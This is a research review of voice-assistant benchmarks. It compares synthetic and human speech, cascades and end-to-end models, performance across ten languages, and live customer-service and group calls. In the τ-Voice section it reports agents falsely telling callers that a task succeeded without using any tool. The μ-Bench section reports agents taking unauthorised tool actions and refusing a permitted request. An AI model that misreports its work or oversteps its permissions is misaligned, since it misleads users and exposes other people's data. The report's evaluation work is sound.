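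All seven configurations that replied in text did better with the synthetic voice than with human speech, but most of the gains were small. Gemini 3 Pro passed 56.6% instead of 55.6%, a difference of four conversations. GPT Realtime gained the most, rising from 24.2% to 29.4%. The paper reports an average improvement of 7.5% relative to each model's starting score, which is about two percentage points. Its results contradict Siegel's statement that the top Gemini models did slightly better with human speech.

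The gain in Voice Editing was 3.5 points, the largest of the four categories. Gosai and colleagues attribute it to transcription removing hesitations and unclear words, which leaves slower and more orderly speech. The synthetic version also changes the voice, accent, pace and background noise, so the comparison can't show which of these changes matters most.

Three models that replied in speech did slightly worse with synthetic input. Gosai and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have optimised them for real voices. However, the drops were one, two and three conversations out of 385, so they could easily be due to chance.

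Synthetic speech therefore seems good enough to rank models roughly, but it makes some look more reliable than they would be with real users. It is a poor choice for testing self-correction, where it differs most from real speech. Similar comparisons in other languages belong with the ten-language extension of this benchmark.

### End-to-end models against cascades

Gosai and colleagues also fed Whisper's transcripts to text models, which tests the first two steps of a cascade. The table gives pass rates in percent. The 385 ordinary conversations are those used in the comparison of voices, and the other 67 involve sound cues, interruptions or remarks to someone else.

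| Model | Audio, ordinary | Transcript, ordinary | Audio, other 67 | Transcript, other 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.6 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 41.6 | 45.7 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 | – | 51.2 | – | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 39.2 | – | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | – | 28.6 | – | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 27.3 | – | 14.9 | – |
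| GPT Realtime | 24.2 | – | 19.4 | – |

Whether a model does better with audio or a transcript depends on the model. In ordinary conversations, Gemini 3 Pro loses almost six points when it reads a transcript instead of hearing the audio, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gains four. Among OpenAI's models at the time, GPT-5 with a transcript passed more than twice as many conversations as GPT Realtime with the audio. Siegel concludes that speech-to-speech models still lag behind cascades, which transcribe speech for a text model, because cascades can use the best text models for reasoning. This fits OpenAI's models but not Gemini 3 Pro, which beat every cascade in the study when given the audio.

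Even with a transcript, no model passed much more than half of the ordinary conversations. Some of these failures must come from transcription errors, but the boat trip example suggests that many would remain even with perfect transcription, because the models reason poorly about a plan that keeps changing.

Models given only transcripts did surprisingly well on the 67 other conversations. GPT-5 passed 24 and GPT-4o passed 16, while GPT-4o's audio version passed 10. The words often reveal the sound. In the drugstore conversation, for instance, the user has just washed his face and is going to bed, so a reader might guess a toothbrush. Interruptions and side remarks can also show up in a transcript. But the two larger Gemini models passed seven and ten more of these conversations with the audio than with transcripts, so they probably do use some of the information in the audio.

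A better recogniser might have helped the cascades. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) measures how often recognisers preserve details such as dates, phone numbers and file paths in 300 recordings of English workplace speech. Whisper large-v3 got 87.3% of these details right. Another recogniser, Parakeet, made about as many word errors overall but got only 78.8% right. For a booking, one wrong date matters more than several missing filler words, so a recogniser's overall error rate is not enough to predict how well a cascade will work.

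Cascades also did well in *AHELM* (2025), which compares audio models on a wide range of tasks beyond conversation. A simple combination of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini Transcribe and GPT-4o ranked 6th out of 17 systems. Its dedicated recogniser handled background noise better than the end-to-end models did, but the cascade was weak at tasks such as identifying music, where a transcript is little help.

None of this measures how long the user has to wait. A cascade and an end-to-end model may both answer correctly in a test but feel very different in a live call.

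### Replying in speech

Models can also lose accuracy when they have to speak their replies. Gosai and colleagues tested four models replying in text and in speech. All four did worse in speech, and the average share of conversations passed fell from 19.4% to 16.8%. The judge read the text that the models produced alongside their speech, so bad pronunciation can't explain the drop.

The strict pass rate understates the largest drop from text to speech. Kimi-Audio, an open-weight model, passed 13.7% of conversations in text and 10.4% in speech, but the average share of rubric items it met fell from 48% to 22%.

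*MiMo-Audio* (2025), a report on a speech model from Xiaomi, found a similar drop with a different test. Xiaomi turned the original MultiChallenge into speech, after removing conversations with too many tables, web addresses or mathematical symbols to read aloud. One version used text for both the conversation history and the model's reply, and the other used speech for both. Kimi-Audio scored 7.07% in the text version and 1.01% in the speech version. All five models listed on Wizwand's *Spoken Dialogue on MultiChallenge Audio (test)*, a page that collects results for this test, scored three to six points lower in the speech version.

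Both the history and the reply change between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't show which one lowers the score. *Audio MultiChallenge* keeps the history the same, which isolates the effect of the reply. With scores this low, neither test gives much evidence of how large the loss would be for a more capable model.

At least one newer model does better in speech than in writing. On Scale AI's leaderboard in April 2026, GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 34.7% when speaking and 29.9% when writing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview still ranked first overall, with its original score of 54.65% for text replies.

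In May, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took the lead among models that reply in speech, with 48.45%, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes the improvement over GPT-Realtime-1.5 as 13.8%. That has to mean percentage points, because 48.45% is about 40% higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5's score of 34.73%.

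The model reached that score only at its highest reasoning setting. Even at the second-highest, GPT-Realtime-2 takes 2.33 seconds to start speaking, while the ideal for live conversation is under half a second, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The leaderboard figures also predate some current voice models, such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, which was released in September 2026, according to Li Dan's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

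## Do models that succeed from a transcript also succeed from speech, in ten languages?

Some models do and others don't, and a model's score from transcripts is a poor predictor of its score from speech. Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 passes 64.0% of conversations from transcripts but only 32.4% from speech, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Omni passes about 60% either way. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* reports these averages over ten languages, using Omnilingua-AudioMC, a multilingual version of *Audio MultiChallenge* that researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba built. For five of the six main models, scores dropped less in English than they did on average in the other languages.

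### Building the same conversations in ten languages

Omnilingua-AudioMC has 354 conversations and 1,404 rubric items. Each conversation exists as speech and as a transcript in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, French, Russian, German, Italian, Thai and Vietnamese, with the same turns, facts and rubric in every language. The dataset keeps the four categories of the English original, with 77 to 100 conversations in each.

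An ordinary translation would ruin many of these tasks by dropping the corrections that the model has to follow. One speaker asks for 80% ground beef, changes it to 85% and then settles on 70%. A fluent translator would keep only the 70%. Another speaker asks for five sticks of butter, then ten, then five again, so the translation has to contain "five" twice.

To avoid this, the researchers had a language model mark the hesitations, repetitions and corrections in the English transcripts. The model then rewrote each message in the target language as a native speaker might say it, keeping every withdrawn value in its original place. It had access to the English conversation and its own earlier translations, which helped keep names and terms consistent.

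The result is both the script for the synthetic voice and the reference transcript, so a model that reads the transcript has to deal with the same stumbles as a model that listens. Some rubric items, such as a limit on the number of English words, didn't carry over to languages like Chinese, so the researchers rewrote them or removed them from all ten languages.

The English conversations are the original human recordings. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, a Google speech synthesiser, generated the speech for the other nine languages. Each synthesised conversation has one of 30 preset voices, which stays the same across languages. A synthetic English version serves as a control.

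Five speech recognisers then transcribed the 16,438 synthetic messages. If even the closest transcript differed from the script by more than 5% of its characters, a language model checked whether the meaning had changed. Of the 521 messages over this threshold, 191 had real defects, and the researchers repaired 176 of them. The repairs changed pass rates by at most 0.15 percentage points. People also checked 50 conversations per language, but the paper does not give the defect rate they found.

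The English original has 452 conversations. The researchers dropped 42 that depend on background sounds, 49 that have defects, and seven for which they couldn't produce a reliable version in every language.

The scoring follows the original, with a fixed history, the assistant's earlier replies as text and o4-mini as the judge.

### How much each model loses

The table gives averages over the ten languages, in percent. The last column shows the change from transcript to speech in the share of individual rubric items met.

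| Model | Conversations passed, transcript | Conversations passed, speech | Change in points | Change in items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | −31.6 | −23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | −8.6 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | −6.9 | −3.8 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4 | 42.4 | −6.1 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 | −2.0 | −0.6 |

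The model that scores highest from transcripts scores lowest from speech. Muse-Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro lose the most with speech (95% intervals of 28.0 to 35.1 points and 6.3 to 10.8 points), and the choice of conversations could not explain losses this large. Requiring every item to pass makes the losses look larger, but Muse-Spark's pass rate on individual items still falls by 23 percentage points.

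Four smaller open-weight models lost between one and five points. They passed only 14 to 30% of conversations from transcripts, so their scores had little room to fall.

These losses come from switching to speech rather than from having several turns, because the transcript version also has several turns. A model that handled a single long spoken request just as badly could get the same results.

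### English can hide losses elsewhere

The next table shows how many points each model loses from transcript to speech. A negative number is a gain.

| Model | English, human voice | English, synthetic voice | Average of the other nine | Range across the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 32.3 | 29.6 (Spanish, Russian) to 34.6 (Japanese) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 4.0 (Russian) to 14.7 (Chinese) |
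| Qwen3.8 Omni | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −3.2 (Thai) to 3.1 (Vietnamese) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 3.1 (Spanish) to 12.1 (Vietnamese) |
| Doubao Seed Lite | −0.8 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 3.7 (Russian, Italian) to 14.4 (Vietnamese) |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | −0.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | −0.9 (Thai) to 6.8 (Vietnamese) |

Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro only in English would understate how much worse it does with speech than with transcripts. The gap is small in English, larger in each of the other nine languages, and more than five times as large in Chinese. Chinese is its best language from transcripts, at 65.5%, but its second worst from speech, at 50.8%. ByteDance's Doubao does slightly better with speech than with transcripts in English but loses 14.4 points in Vietnamese.

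With the human English recordings, five of the six models lose less in English than they do on average in the other languages. With the synthetic voice, which is the fairer comparison, only Muse-Spark, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao lose less in English, and Qwen3.5 loses more in English than in the other languages. English results can therefore badly understate the loss in other languages, but not for every model.

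Differences between individual languages are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss is 10 to 20 points in Chinese and −1 to 9 in Russian, so these two languages probably differ, but many pairs with closer losses may not. The paper gives no interval for the difference between English and the average of the other languages.

Every model has its lowest pass rate from speech in either Thai or Vietnamese. Qwen3.8 passes 54.0% of the spoken conversations in Thai, compared with 64.1% in Spanish. This gap is not due to speech, because Qwen3.8 passes even fewer of the Thai conversations from transcripts (50.8%).

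### Successes that a small average loss conceals

An average loss near zero doesn't mean that a model succeeds on the same tasks from speech as from text. To check this, the researchers calculated survival:

survival = items passed from both transcript and speech / items passed from the transcript

Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 items from the transcript and 80 from speech, so the average loss is zero. If the model passes only 70 of the items both ways, survival is 70/80, or 87.5%. Someone who switches from typing to talking would lose ten items that worked before and gain ten that didn't.

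Qwen3.8 passes 93.7% as many conversations from speech as from transcripts. Counting each language separately, it fails 374 conversations from speech that it passes from transcripts, more than a tenth of the total. It passes nearly as many others from speech that it fails from transcripts.

Some of this must be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The researchers generated only one set of replies per condition, so they can't tell how many successes would repeat on a second run from the same transcript. If a model had a 94% chance of passing each item on any given run, it would pass about 94% of its transcript successes again from speech, even if speech did no harm. Qwen3.8's result could be largely due to chance.

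Muse-Spark passes 86% of items from transcripts, but only 68.8% of the items it passes that way also pass from speech. Random variation between runs can't explain this drop on its own. In a second, independent run on the transcripts, we would expect the model to pass at least 86% of the items it passed the first time.

The table gives survival by category, in percent.

| Category | Muse-Spark 1.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8 Omni | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Doubao Seed Lite | Qwen3.5 Omni |
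|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference memory | 61.3 | 79.8 | 88.4 | 80.9 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| Instruction retention | 56.9 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| Self-coherence | 84.6 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 91.4 |
| Voice Editing | 68.0 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 92.1 |

The Voice Editing category, which covers spoken changes of mind, surprisingly has the highest survival for every model except Muse-Spark. This is partly because its items are easier, and easier items are more likely to survive by chance. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro passes 92% of Voice Editing items from transcripts, compared with 77% of inference memory items.

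Self-coherence is a fairer comparison with inference memory, because Gemini 3.1 Pro passes almost the same share of both from transcripts (78% and 77%). From speech, it repeats 92.6% of its self-coherence successes but only 79.8% of its inference memory successes. This is probably because self-coherence depends on what the assistant said earlier, which remains text in both versions, while inference memory depends on what the user said, which becomes audio.

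The share of transcript successes that are also successes from speech varies by language too. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on inference memory, it is 86.2% in Thai and 71.2% in Vietnamese. For Muse-Spark on instruction retention, it is 40.4% in Japanese.

### Replacing speech with the model's own transcripts

The researchers next tried to find out which part of the spoken conversation causes the trouble. They had each model transcribe the user's messages, saved the transcripts, and gave them back to the same model in place of some or all of the audio. Muse-Spark passed these percentages of conversations:

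| | Latest message as audio | Latest message as transcript |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier messages as audio** | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| **Earlier messages as transcripts** | 52.5 | 58.6 |

Replacing the earlier messages adds 20.1 points, and replacing the latest one adds 6.2. Replacing both adds 26.2, almost exactly the sum of the two.

Muse-Spark recovers 26.2 of the 31.6 points it loses from speech when it answers from its own transcripts. It evidently recognises most of the words, since its transcripts are good enough to answer from, but it does badly when answering directly from the sound. Transcripts from a separate recogniser, Gemini 3.5 Flash, raise its score a little further, to 61.9%.

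Speech recognition results from another source also suggest that mishearing is not the whole explanation. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), Alibaba's technical report, gives word error rates across 60 languages of 23.6% for Muse-Spark and 32.1% for Doubao. Yet Doubao loses only six points in Omnilingua-AudioMC when it gets speech instead of a transcript. This comparison is rough, because most of the 60 languages are not in the conversation test.

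### Does Muse-Spark forget what it heard?

Replacing earlier messages may produce a larger gain than replacing the latest one (20.1 points versus 6.2) because there are more of them. The conversations average 5.2 user messages, so about 4.2 are earlier ones, and replacing them gains about 4.8 points per message. This calculation is rough because messages differ in length and importance, but the results are what one would expect if every spoken message did some harm, whether or not the model had to remember it for long. The larger gain is therefore not clear evidence of poor memory for speech.

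A further control supports the same conclusion. When Muse-Spark receives perfect transcripts of the earlier messages and only the latest one as speech, it passes 54.8% of conversations, 9.2 points below its score from a full transcript, even though it has no earlier speech to remember.

The researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the effect of a message's position from the effect of how much audio was replaced. A better experiment would replace one message at a time, and compare replacing an earlier message that contains a necessary fact with replacing the latest message, when the two are of similar length.

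Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 54.4% when every message is audio, 60.1% when transcripts replace the earlier messages, 57.1% when a transcript replaces only the latest message, and 60.8% when transcripts replace all of them. Replacing the earlier messages helps more than replacing the latest one in all ten languages, as it does for Muse-Spark. Gemini's average difference is 3.0 points (95% interval 1.0 to 5.1). None of the replacements helps Qwen3.8, and replacing every message lowers its score by 1.4 points.

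The researchers also looked at conversations that each model passed from the reference transcript but failed from speech, and counted how many it passed again after one of the partial replacements. Muse-Spark recovered 76% of them. Qwen3.8 recovered 69%, although neither replacement raised its average score. Many of these recoveries therefore probably result from trying again, which makes the average scores better evidence.

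Another test measures directly whether speech becomes harder to use as it recedes into the past. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Vox-Infinity*, asked models for details such as phone numbers and train IDs from recorded dialogues that average 36 turns. The earlier dialogue was either text or audio. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy depended on how far back it had to go:

| Earliest detail needed | Text history | Audio history | Difference in points |
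|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 minutes back | 80.3 | 63.2 | 17.1 |
| 2 to 4 minutes back | 77.6 | 62.6 | 15.0 |
| 4 to 8 minutes back | 66.1 | 54.8 | 11.3 |

Accuracy falls with distance for both transcripts and speech, but the gap between them narrows. Qwen3.5-Plus shows the same pattern. The models seem to have trouble using the audio from the start, and there is no sign that they lose information from it faster than from text.

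Gemini 3.1 Pro loses 16 points overall on these dialogues, which come from English sources, and 2.8 points on Omnilingua-AudioMC's English conversations. A small loss in a five-turn conversation therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss in a much longer one.

*The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) gives more evidence that audio does not cause every failure involving earlier turns. It tested two speech models on conversation histories made from English recordings. When other turns supported a wrong answer, accuracy from audio fell by 5.5 points for one model and 8.6 for the other. Accuracy also fell when the models read transcripts, and for one model it fell more than with audio.

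Developers of voice assistants would benefit from testing whether their model does better when it transcribes each message before answering. Transcribing first would help Muse-Spark a great deal but would not help Qwen3.8. It also takes extra processing and loses the speaker's tone. When Cheng and colleagues asked about emotions expressed earlier in a conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 57.5% of the time with an audio history and 53.2% with text.

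### How far to trust the results

The main weakness is that all the non-English speech is synthetic. Switching from human to synthetic English speech changed Muse-Spark's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores by less than one point, but lowered Qwen3.5's by 4.5 points. This English-only control can't show whether the synthetic Thai or Vietnamese voice is as good as the English one.

The models' own transcripts suggest that the synthetic speech was clear enough to understand. Gemini 3.1 Pro passes 50.8% of the Chinese conversations from speech and 61.3% from its own transcripts of the same recordings, not far below the 65.5% it reaches from the reference text. In Vietnamese, Doubao passes 35.9% from speech, 47.2% from its own transcripts and 50.3% from the reference text. The models couldn't have transcribed badly garbled speech this well, so poor audio doesn't explain most of the large losses in these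 two cases. The losses might be larger or smaller with human speech, which has accents and background noise.

Keeping the assistant's earlier replies as text makes the test easier in one respect, because the model has a clean written record of half the conversation. The model's own mistakes also can't accumulate, because the history is fixed, as it is in some other tests.

The choice of judge seems to matter less. GPT-5.6 Terra re-graded all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to speech and agreed with o4-mini on 94.5% of the verdicts. The average share of conversations passed differed by one point between the two judges. On a sample of 60 conversations, they put Muse-Spark's loss in rubric items at 23.1 and 22.6 points. But both judges are OpenAI models and might make the same grading mistakes in Thai or Japanese. The original benchmark's comparison with human graders covered only English.

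The researchers' ties to Alibaba are also relevant because its model, Qwen3.8, ranks first from speech in all ten languages. Alibaba's own technical report gives closer scores on the original English benchmark, with 71.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 71.5 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. In Omnilingua-AudioMC's English recordings, Qwen3.8 leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 61.6% to 52.0%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the original benchmark includes conversations that depend on background sounds and the technical report doesn't specify which score it uses. An independent rerun using the public code would be worthwhile, preferably with OpenAI's speech models, which the study left out.

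Muse-Spark's steep drop on speech is harder to attribute to a biased test, because the model scores highest of all on the same conversations and rubrics when it reads the reference transcripts.

### Other multilingual speech tests

No other published test appears to compare transcripts with speech for the same models, over several turns and in several languages. The closest, *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), tests text and voice systems on simulated customer-service calls in six languages. Text systems completed more tasks in every language, with leads ranging from 16.8 points in Spanish to 41.1 in Korean. The text and voice systems used different models, so these gaps combine the effect of speech with differences in the models' ability.

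The voice results also vary by language. Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi came within 3.2 points of English, while Mandarin was 8.4 points lower and Korean 14.7. Omnilingua-AudioMC also found that English results predict performance well in some languages and poorly in others. Fukuda and colleagues tested spoken conversation in English and Japanese too, but focused on live turn-taking.

Results for Chinese conflict. *SEA-HELM Audio* (Adila, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested cascades on single questions in a synthetic voice. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points in Chinese and by 16 to 19 in English, the reverse of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pattern in conversation. The format may be partly responsible, because spoken English letters are easy to confuse and the Chinese version used Chinese words in place of the option letters A to D. The systems also differ, since a cascade depends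 on its recogniser and an end-to-end model does not.

On instructions with exact requirements, such as a word limit, the same cascades lost 21 to 28 points in English and 40 in Tamil. One misheard word can completely change such an instruction. Each result comes from only 105 prompts, but a 40-point loss is too large to be due to chance.

Results from India suggest that the type of system matters too. In *VoiceAgentBench*, pipelines that transcribed speech with Whisper and passed it to a text model consistently beat end-to-end models at operating software tools in six Indian languages. *IndicFDB* found that newer commercial voice systems replied to a user's interruption about equally well in most of its ten languages. The exception was GPT Live, whose average rating fell from 4.98 out of 5 in English to 4.00 in Gujarati, while Gemini 3.8 Live scored 4.95 in Gujarati.

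Omnilingua-AudioMC's ten languages include no low-resource languages, in which even single questions can be too hard for models. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) tested speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects. Several open models scored near 25% in Yoruba and Zulu, the level expected from random guessing, and Qwen2.5-Omni reached only about 29% in Yoruba. Only Gemini remained usable. The other models would have almost no successes in these languages, so a multi-turn test could barely measure any further loss.

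## How well do voice agents complete tasks in live calls?

Voice agents talk to a caller and operate software, such as a booking system, on the caller's behalf. They still fail many simulated customer-service calls, even in English. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the best of three commercial voice agents completed 38% of calls with noise, accents and interruptions, while GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text. A newer voice model has since reached 52% or 67%, depending on who ran the test. There is much less evidence for other languages, and most of it comes from recorded speech.

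### Why a live call is harder to test

In a recorded test such as *Audio MultiChallenge*, every model gets the same messages, which stay the same whatever the model does. In a live call, the agent affects what the caller says and when. If the agent starts talking while the caller is reading out an order number, the caller may stop, start again or talk over the agent.

The agent also has to judge when to speak. A silence may mean the caller has finished speaking or has paused to look for a receipt. "Mm-hmm" usually means "go on", and "hold on" may be addressed to someone else in the room.

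An early error can prevent a voice agent from completing the rest of a task. Suppose Mina Torsey calls from a busy street to change her delivery address. The agent hears "Nina Dorsey", searches the customer database for that name and finds nothing. It asks her to spell her surname and gets it right, but then searches for "Nina Torsey", combining the corrected surname with the first name it misheard. This search fails too. Without finding her account, the agent can't change the address, however well it understands the rest of the call.

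This call is invented, but Ray and colleagues found that identifying the caller was the main obstacle in the failed calls they examined. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. Some agents also falsely reported success. One told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having used any tool.

### How τ-Voice works

Ray and colleagues, most of whom work at the customer-service company Sierra, presented *τ-Voice* at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It uses 278 tasks from an existing text benchmark: 114 for a shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline. The main check is whether the database ends up in the correct state, so an agent that is polite but changes the wrong order fails.

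GPT-4.1 plays the caller, and a speech synthesiser reads its words in one of seven voices. The caller and the agent exchange audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, and both can speak during the same step. The commercial voice services measure time by the audio they receive, not by the clock, so the simulation can pause between steps while GPT-4.1 generates the caller's next words. The caller normally waits for one second of silence before replying. While the agent is talking, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt.

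In one call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, the agent cut in with "Hello!" while the caller was still explaining the problem. Later it went silent for five seconds after the caller interrupted, and it answered "Sure, take your time" to a remark meant for someone else.

Each agent took the calls under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers have American accents and never interrupt, and the audio is phone quality with no background noise. The realistic condition adds other accents, noise, dropped audio, coughs and interruptions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and the average weights the three areas equally.

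| System | Shop | Airline | Phone company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI voice, clean | 48 | 46 | 58 | 51 |
| xAI voice, realistic | 39 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| OpenAI voice, clean | 71 | 48 | 28 | 49 |
| OpenAI voice, realistic | 45 | 40 | 21 | 35 |
| Google voice, clean | 45 | 28 | 20 | 31 |
| Google voice, realistic | 30 | 30 | 18 | 26 |

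The voice models are Grok Voice Agent, GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini Live 2.5 Flash.

### How much of the gap is due to speech?

The 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent in the clean condition can't all be attributed to speech, because they are different models. GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, which a voice agent can't do without keeping the caller waiting. Even the two text models score 31 points apart.

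Comparing the voice agents with GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, gives a more cautious estimate of how much speech lowers scores. In the clean condition, xAI's agent is only 3 points behind GPT-4.1, OpenAI's 5 and Google's 23. In the realistic condition, the gaps grow to 16, 19 and 28 points. Speech could therefore lower xAI's score on clean calls by anywhere from 3 to 34 points, depending on which text model its agent most resembles. The true effect could also fall outside this range, because nobody has measured how well the voice models do the same tasks in writing.

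Results also vary widely between areas, which the averages don't show. xAI's agent beats GPT-4.1 by 24 points on phone company tasks and trails it by 28 on shop tasks. The shop tasks are the most informative because the two text models are only five points apart, so the choice of baseline matters less. On these tasks, OpenAI's agent comes within 5 points of GPT-4.1 in clean calls, while xAI's and Google's are about 30 points behind.

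Voice agents seem to fail because of faulty reasoning as well as mishearing. Ray and colleagues examined 43 failed clean calls on tasks that two text models had completed but most voice agents hadn't. The first serious error was faulty reasoning by the agent in 13 calls, mishearing in 10 and a mistake by the simulated caller in nine. Among 48 failures on tasks that most agents completed only in clean conditions, faulty reasoning and mishearing caused 16 each.

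A better comparison would test one model on the same tasks in text and in speech. Even that would measure only the difference in performance between the two, not how much performance the model loses in conversation.

### Noise, accents and turn-taking

The drop from clean to realistic calls is easier to interpret because the voice model stays the same. Ray and colleagues also added noise, accents and turn-taking separately on the shop tasks. Turn-taking here includes interruptions, listening sounds such as "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to other people. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

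| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| With accents | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| With turn-taking | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| With all three | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

Accents lower agents' scores the most on average, but the effect varies by provider. xAI's agent loses 18 points and Google's loses only one. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, turn-taking causes the largest drop, but it doesn't seem to lower xAI's score.

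With 114 tasks, scores could change by up to about ten points by chance. This may explain why xAI's agent did better with all three difficulties than with accents alone, since noise and interruptions probably don't make an accent easier to understand. The 18-point loss is a reason to test with real speakers, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the loss they would experience, because the accents are synthetic and the voices differ in more than accent.

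Each agent also had a different problem with turn-taking. OpenAI's reacted fastest, after 0.9 seconds on average, but correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, listening sounds and remarks to other people. xAI's ignored 57% of these but interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns. Google's interrupted much less often but sometimes failed to reply.

The small effect of noise in this test may depend on the kind of noise. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a later test of voice agents, compared four backgrounds. Across all agents, 38.7% of calls were completed with clean audio and 41.4% with street noise, but only 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Other people's speech evidently does far more harm than traffic, probably because the agent can't tell whose words to act on. Settings also matter, since the researchers ran some agents without noise reduction.

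Spoken corrections are also harder to handle in live calls. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested six voice systems on unscripted human speech and found that none reliably handled corrections made mid-sentence. It attributes this to early processing, which makes the systems fast but often commits them to a request before the caller corrects it.

### Newer voice agents

Voice agents improved quickly after these tests. Sierra's *τ-voice*, a later account of the benchmark by its developers, reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast, from April 2026. The newer score is about 79% of the best text models' score. Sierra credits most of the latest gain to reasoning, which earlier voice models lacked.

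When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran τ-Voice itself, the same Grok model completed 52.1% of tasks, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads with 52% Real‑World Success*. That is 15 points lower, too large a difference over 278 tasks to be chance, so the two runs probably used different settings. Until someone explains the difference, neither figure is safe to quote without naming who ran the test.

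In the same run, GPT-Realtime-2 completed 39.8% of tasks, only one point more than GPT-Realtime-1.5, although it had scored almost 14 points higher than that model on *Audio MultiChallenge*. Improvement on recorded conversations evidently doesn't guarantee improvement in live calls. OpenAI describes GPT-Realtime-2 as having GPT-5-class reasoning. If that is accurate, weaker reasoning can't explain much of its 45-point gap from GPT-5's text score.

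A voice agent has less time to reason than a text agent. Setting GPT-Realtime-2 to minimal reasoning roughly halves its delay, to 1.12 seconds, but lowers its score on a set of spoken reasoning questions from 96.6% to 71.8%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*.

*VAmoS Part Deux* suggests that calls remained difficult in September 2026. Grok Voice scored highest, at 44.7%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live. The average across all agents was 29.1%. The tasks differ from τ-Voice's, so the lower scores don't mean that the agents got worse.

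### Several people in one call

A family in a car or a group at a restaurant may share one voice agent. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents with simulated groups of two to seven people, each with their own goals and permissions. It varied group size, speech quality and the amount of follow-up in 100 scenarios, for 800 cases in total. An agent passes a case only if it deals correctly with every person and reveals nothing private.

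In scenarios without software tools, Grok Voice 3.0 passed 62.2% of cases, GPT-Realtime-2 58.4% and Gemini 3.8 Live 53.3%. None of the eight open-weight models reached 20%. Grok Voice 3.0 also topped a general speech-to-speech ranking in October, as Riley reported in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google...* (2026). But in μ-Bench's scenarios with tools, GPT-Realtime-2 led with 65.4% and Grok Voice 3.0 came third with 57.6%.

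Many of these successes involved actions that the agent had no permission to take. In one restaurant scenario, Cameron asked how many people the reservation was for. Gemini confused Cameron with Avery and looked up the booking under Avery's name. It also refused Blake's request to split the bill, although Blake had permission. When Lin and colleagues counted any unauthorised use of a tool as a failure, success rates fell to 52.5% for GPT-Realtime-2, from 65.0% to 46.8% for Gemini and from 50.0% to 26.0% for ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0.

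Every agent that passed any cases succeeded less often with larger groups. For the four commercial agents that could use tools, success rates were 20 to 29% lower, in relative terms, with four to seven people than with two or three. Strict scoring alone would cause some of this drop. An agent with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each person would satisfy everyone in a group of three 73% of the time, but everyone in a group of five only 59% of the time.

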